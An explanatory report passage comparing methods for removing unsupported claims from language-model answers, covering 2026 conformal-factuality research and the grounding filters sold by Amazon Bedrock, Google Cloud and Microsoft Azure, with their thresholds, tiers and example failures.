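Under the original method, one false claim among 20 makes the whole answer a failure. *IntroConformal* (2026), which checks descriptions of images, instead limits the expected share of false claims among those it keeps, so the same answer would count as 5% wrong. This permits longer answers, but it is unsuitable when one error could do serious harm, as in a list of medicine doses.

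Deleting claims separately can also break an argument. If an answer uses 18 − 15 = 3 to conclude that readmissions fell by a sixth, deleting the subtraction leaves the conclusion unsupported. *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) describes a method that maps which claims depend on which and filters them without breaking those links. The method requires knowing the correct dependencies, which may be unavailable in practice.

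Deletion can also leave too little to be useful. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested the guarantee on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers from reference texts supplied to it. At high target levels, the method often produced empty or uninformative answers. The guarantee also failed when the new prompts differed from the labelled ones or when the researchers added distracting material. A hospital that calibrates the method on routine discharge letters therefore can't rely on the same threshold for research papers. Small entailment models scored claims at least as well as large language models asked for their confidence, using less than a hundredth of the computation.

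In *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026), Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues select whole answers instead of removing individual claims. A judge model estimates the chance that each claim is correct if the earlier ones are, and the software multiplies these estimates to score the answer. An answer with four claims rated 0.95 scores about 0.81. The system draws from answers whose scores reach a calibrated threshold, and can abstain if the model produces none. On biographies and mathematics problems, the method kept to the target error rate and gave more useful answers than removing claims did, especially where claims depended on one another.

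### Filters that companies sell

Amazon, Google and Microsoft sell filters that compare an answer with supplied documents. The table summarises how their makers describe them.

| Filter | Inputs | Score and threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Bedrock | Source, question and answer | Separate scores for grounding and relevance; customer sets a minimum from 0 to 0.99 for each | Blocks the answer and shows a set message, or only reports the result |
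| Google Cloud | Answer and up to 200 reference texts | Support score from 0 to 1; citation threshold of 0.6 by default | Returns scores and citations for the customer's software to act on |
| Microsoft Azure | Answer and sources, plus the question when there is one | Yes-or-no verdict, with the share of text that lacks support | Reports the unsupported text; can also rewrite it |

Bedrock has two tiers that treat inferences differently. According to *Use contextual grounding check to filter hallucinations in responses*, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, the default "Classic" tier lowers an answer's score for any information not stated in the source, including reasonable inferences. It could therefore penalize a hospital summary for saying "fell by about a sixth". The "Standard" tier allows reasoning, and AWS suggests starting with that tier and thresholds of 0.7. A higher score means better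 support, so raising the threshold blocks more answers. AWS's *Use Guardrails to prevent hallucinations in generative AI applications* recommends a high threshold for a public-facing finance product, where errors are costly.

The filter can act too late if users see the answer as the model writes it. AWS warns that a user may receive an entire irrelevant answer before the filter flags it.

Google Cloud's *Check grounding with RAG* treats each sentence as one claim and requires the references to support all of it. In Google's example, the references name James Cameron as the director of *Titanic* and Kate Winslet as one of its stars. An answer that correctly names Cameron but adds "It starred Brad Pitt and Kate Winslet" scores 0.54, and the second sentence gets no citation even though it is half right. The overall score roughly matches the share of supported claims, so a ten-sentence answer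 with one invented sentence might still score near 0.9. To catch that sentence, a customer can turn on the optional scores for individual claims. Google Cloud says the check takes under half a second.

None of these companies' guides gives a recall or false positive rate, so customers have to measure both on their own answers. AWS recommends retesting thresholds after switching tiers, because the same answer can get a different score on the new tier.

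Microsoft's customers can choose to flag unsupported text or filter it out. According to Microsoft's setup guide for these controls, the flagging mode also returns the start and end positions of the unsupported text, which software could use to underline it. Microsoft estimates that each checkpoint adds 50 to 100 milliseconds.

Microsoft's *Groundedness detection* also describes a correction feature, still in preview, that rewrites unsupported text to match the source. If a patient is Jane in the source but Kevin in the summary, the feature changes the name to Jane. The Decoder's *Microsoft unveils AI hallucination 'correction' tool* reports that Microsoft promises only that the corrected text will follow the documents more closely, not that it will be accurate.

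One of Microsoft's examples shows how a correction can introduce a new problem. A user asks for the current interest rate, and the model answers 5%. The source reads "As of July 2024, the interest rate is 4.5%", so the feature changes the answer to "The interest rate is 4.5%". The number now matches the source, but without the date, the user has no warning that the rate may be outdated.
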